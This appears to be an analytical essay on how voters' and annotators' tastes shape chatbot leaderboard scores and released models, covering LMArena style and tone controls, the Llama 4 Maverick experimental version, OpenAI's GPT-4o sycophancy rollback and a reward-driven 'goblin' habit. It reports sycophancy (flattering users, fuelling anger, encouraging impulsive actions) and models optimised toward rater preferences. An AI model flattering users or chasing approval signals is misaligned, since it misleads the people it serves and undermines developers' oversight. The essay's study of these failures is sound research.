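None of these studies trained a chatbot on a mix of datasets that conflict over humour, tone or criticism and then measured that feature in its responses. Movva and colleagues warn about such mixtures, but their training experiment changed labels within one dataset.

In a fairly simple experiment, researchers could train the same chatbot on different mixtures of Reddit and HH-RLHF data, using 10,000 pairs and the same settings each time. They would then ask each chatbot for advice and count the responses that contain jokes. With 1,000 questions and jokes in about 15% of the responses, the margin of error would be roughly two percentage points, not including the judge's mistakes.

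Half of the questions should read like forum posts and half like short messages to a chatbot. If the chatbot joked more with both kinds as the share of Reddit data grew, it would have learned something like an average of the datasets. If it joked more only with the forum-style questions, it would have learned to tell the datasets apart.

Reddit comments differ from chatbot responses in many ways, so more Reddit data might make a chatbot joke more even if the votes were unrelated to humour. To check this, the researchers could repeat the training without the pairs that differ in humour. Ivison and colleagues trained chatbots on 14 datasets for a single comparison, so cost probably isn't what prevents this check.

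## Effects on leaderboards and released models

A leaderboard score reflects both how good a chatbot's answers are and how much the voters like its manner, so a different group of voters could rank the same chatbots differently. Companies face a similar problem when they use user feedback to decide how a chatbot should behave.

### How voters' tastes enter a score

LMArena, which has since renamed itself Arena, reports chatbots' Bradley-Terry scores on a scale like that of Elo ratings in chess. If $R$ is a chatbot's score,

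$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

A chatbot with a 50-point lead should win 57% of the time, and one with a 100-point lead should win 64%.

Suppose two chatbots give equally good advice, but one adds a joke to half of its responses. If voters choose the joking response 70% of the time, the joking chatbot wins 60% of all comparisons and leads by 70 Elo points. If crowdworkers choose the joking response only 35% of the time, it wins 42.5% of comparisons and trails by 53 points.

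Real chatbots joke much less than this. The two responses differ in humour in only about 5% of LMArena pairs, and a chatbot that joked in 5% of its responses would gain about 7 points from voters who like jokes. Length and formatting differ in most pairs, so they can have a larger effect on the ranking.

### Reversing 1,000 votes

Movva and colleagues tested how much voters' dislike of refusals affects the scores. They recalculated the scores after reversing the 1,000 votes they had also reversed to train a safer reward model. The scores of 16 of the 30 chatbots changed by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. Newer chatbots with high scores tended to lose the most, and Movva and colleagues suggest that these chatbots refuse less often.

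Deleting those votes would have moved the scores less than reversing them. For example, if a chatbot wins 500 of 1,000 comparisons and loses 100 because it refused, reversing those 100 votes raises its score by 70 points, while deleting them raises it by 39.

The shifts are also surprisingly large for 1,000 reversed votes. Each reversal changes the results of two chatbots, so 2,000 results change in total. Moving an evenly matched chatbot by 50 points requires changing about 7% of its results. For 16 chatbots to move that far, they could have averaged at most about 1,800 comparisons each, unless the way the researchers anchored the scale moved many scores together.

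The scores come from two filtered public releases of LMArena data, not from the live rankings. Arena now counts more than 82 million votes, and reversing 1,000 of them would make no visible difference. But the experiment shows that a ranking can depend heavily on one taste if that taste decides a large enough share of a chatbot's comparisons.

### Controlling for style

LMSYS, in *Does style matter?* (2024), tried to separate style from content. LMSYS was the research group that ran the leaderboard at the time, and it wanted to explain why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. It added four style differences to the regression:

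$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4)$$

Here each $\beta$ is a chatbot's strength, and the $z$ terms are relative differences in length, headings, lists and bold type. For length, LMSYS divides the difference between the two responses by their combined length, so a 20-token difference counts for much more between responses of 20 and 40 tokens than between responses of 500 and 520.

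Length had a coefficient of 0.249. If LMSYS measured the differences in standard deviations, which seems likely, a response one standard deviation longer than its rival wins 56% of the time when the chatbots are otherwise equal, which is equivalent to 43 points. The coefficients for lists, headings and bold type were between 0.019 and 0.031, or 3 to 5 points each. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because responses with lists tend to be longer.

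This is how the overall ranks of some chatbots changed:

| Chatbot | Original rank | Controlling for length | Controlling for formatting | Controlling for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

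(LMSYS says that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but its overall rank stayed the same. On hard prompts it went from fourth to third.)

Claude 3 Opus gained eight places from the formatting control and two from the length control, even though length has the larger coefficient. A chatbot's rank depends on both how far its style differs from its rivals' and how much voters care about the difference.

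LMSYS warns that its analysis is observational. A response to a reasoning problem may be long because it shows its steps, and voters may prefer it because the steps help. Controlling for length would then understate the quality of the chatbot's responses.

Style control should make rankings from different groups of voters more comparable, because it removes each group's average taste for the four features. It leaves in tastes that the regression doesn't measure, including those for humour, compliance with harmful requests or agreement with a user's mistakes. LMSYS mentioned words associated with refusals as a possible extra feature but didn't include them in this version.

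### Controlling for tone

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emojis and tone to the regression. Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled the chatbot's side of each conversation with one of five tones, from very negative to very positive. With these controls, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7, which has a plainer style, rose.

Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative responses also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Arena suggests that this happens when users ask chatbots to "roast" them and vote for the one that does.

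These win rates probably exaggerate the effect of tone. LMArena notes that recent chatbots seem more expressive than older ones, and recent chatbots are usually better in other ways too. In the regression, which controls for each chatbot's strength, a very positive tone has a coefficient of only 0.029, compared with 0.238 for length. The coefficient for emojis is −0.004, so voters don't seem to favour emojis in themselves.

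Tone is also hard to separate from correctness. In LMArena's example of a negative tone, the chatbot complains that the user didn't need to say Sally is a girl, then claims that she has seven sisters when she has one. In the example of a very negative tone, it correctly says that a question about transporting Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge is nonsense. Voters could reject the first response because it is wrong and the second because it is blunt, and these reasons can't be distinguished using a label for tone.

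### What the site does now

Arena still publishes style-controlled rankings for text. In *Text style control is out of sync*, the user andreferretti pointed out that the published data lacked a recent Gemini model, and an Arena staff member then added it.

Arena also reports a "rank spread" for each chatbot, which is the range of ranks that are plausible given the statistical uncertainty in the scores. This range accounts only for the limited number of votes, not for how the ranking would change if different people voted.

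A newer ranking method gives past voters' tastes more influence. In July 2026, Arena launched AutoEvals, which rank chatbots using reward models based on millions of users' preferences, according to its *Product Changelog* (2026). A reward model that Movva and colleagues trained on LMArena votes scored unsafe responses higher, so Arena's could do the same unless its developers corrected for this.

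### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. LMArena hosted a different version around that time, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, and users soon noticed that the two behaved differently.

LMArena responded on 8 April that Meta had not interpreted its policy the way it expects developers to, and that Meta should have made clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of that version's comparisons, promised to add the public version to the leaderboard and changed its policies.

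Findeis and colleagues measured the difference by giving the prompts from the published comparisons to the public version and having their LLM judge compare its responses with the experimental version's. A positive strength in the table means the experimental version showed the trait more. The last column gives the strength of LMArena voters' preference for the same trait in 2024.

| Trait | Experimental version compared with public version | LMArena voters' preference |
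|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.97 | 0.16 |
| More concise | −0.75 | −0.09 |
| More formal language | −0.37 | 0.03 |
| More avoidant tone | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Acknowledges limitations or uncertainty more | −0.03 | −0.05 |

A strength of 0.97 means that the judge found the experimental version more verbose in at least 97% of pairs. That version also had strengths of 0.96 for bold and italic text and 0.95 for both enthusiasm and engagement with the user.

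Most of these differences match what LMArena's voters like. Formal language is only a slight exception, since voters also prefer clearly casual responses.

The same changes would probably have pleased some other audiences too. Annotators in MultiPref and PRISM favour long responses even more than LMArena's voters do, and those in MultiPref like enthusiasm. The drop in formality suits LMArena's voters better than PRISM's annotators, who prefer formal language. The experimental version suited LMArena's voters, but most of its measured traits are not evidence that Meta tailored it to them in particular.

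The measurements can't show what Meta intended. A company could get a long-winded, enthusiastic chatbot by aiming for a high rank on LMArena, or by training on feedback from its own users, if their tastes are similar to those of LMArena's voters. In its statement, LMArena mentioned human preference but didn't specify whose. We also can't tell how much of the experimental version's score came from its style, because nobody voted on the responses that Findeis and colleagues generated with the public version.

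### The GPT-4o rollback

Later that month, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to reverse it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI combines several weighted reward signals during reinforcement learning. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company says that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable responses.

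OpenAI also says that each change had looked beneficial by itself. A made-up example shows how individually harmless changes can add up. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering response one point below a frank one, and each of three changes raises the flattering response's score by 0.4 points. Any one change leaves the flattering response 0.6 points behind, but all three together put it 0.2 points ahead, and training starts to make flattery more common.

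Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations gave good results, but none of those it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The small share of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. OpenAI gave the users' reaction more weight than the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

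We can interpret this as a conflict between sources of feedback inside one company, with users' ratings favouring agreeable responses and the primary signal and some testers favouring more restrained ones, though OpenAI doesn't describe it that way. The case is only similar to a conflict between preference datasets, because OpenAI hasn't said whose judgements the primary signal was based on, and users give a thumbs-up to a single response rather than choosing between two.

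The A/B tests were a poor check on this problem because they measured much the same thing as the new reward. OpenAI's metrics for such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users' ratings favour flattery, training on them will produce a more flattering chatbot, which users will then rate highly. To notice the problem, a company would need a source of feedback with different biases, such as the expert testers.

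OpenAI said in an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Someone may enjoy a compliment at first but trust the chatbot less after a month of compliments, so even one person's early and later feedback can conflict. OpenAI planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also said that a single default couldn't suit 500 million weekly users, and promised a choice of personalities.

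### Goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The company traced the problem to one of those personalities, "Nerdy", whose instructions called for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so its responses had about 78 times as many mentions on average as the rest.

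A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style caused the habit of using "goblin" and "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to score responses containing either word higher than other responses to the same problem. OpenAI mentions preference data only as one way the habit might have spread, so this wasn't a conflict between preference datasets.

The case is still relevant to the idea that a model can suit groups with different tastes if it is told which group the user belongs to. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, so the model had a clear signal for when to be playful. But as mentions of goblins and gremlins increased during training in responses with those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without them. Labelling the users who like jokes might fail in the same way, and users who didn't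 want jokes would get more of them.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then and also overused these words, so OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them in Codex, its coding tool.

### What a release can establish

The cause is clearer in some of these cases than in others. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the LMArena scores, they changed only the labels, so the reversed votes must have caused the shifts. OpenAI's evidence on goblins is also fairly strong, because it compared responses to the same problems under one reward. But the two versions of Maverick may have differed in any part of their training, and the GPT-4o update combined several changes. OpenAI calls its explanation of that update an early assessment.

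Findeis and colleagues tracked three families of chatbots over about a year and found that ChatGPT's traits were less stable than Claude's or Gemini's. Such measurements can reveal that a company changed its chatbot's tone, but not which data or reward caused the change, even if more releases are measured. OpenAI could test whether the thumbs-up signal caused the change in GPT-4o by repeating the training without that signal and leaving everything else the same.

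Outside researchers could test part of the Maverick case by recruiting annotators like PRISM's to judge the comparisons that LMArena published, without showing them the original votes. If the experimental version won much less often with these annotators, its high score would have depended partly on who was voting. To measure the effect of the customisation, the researchers would also need to have the annotators compare the experimental version's responses with the public version's.
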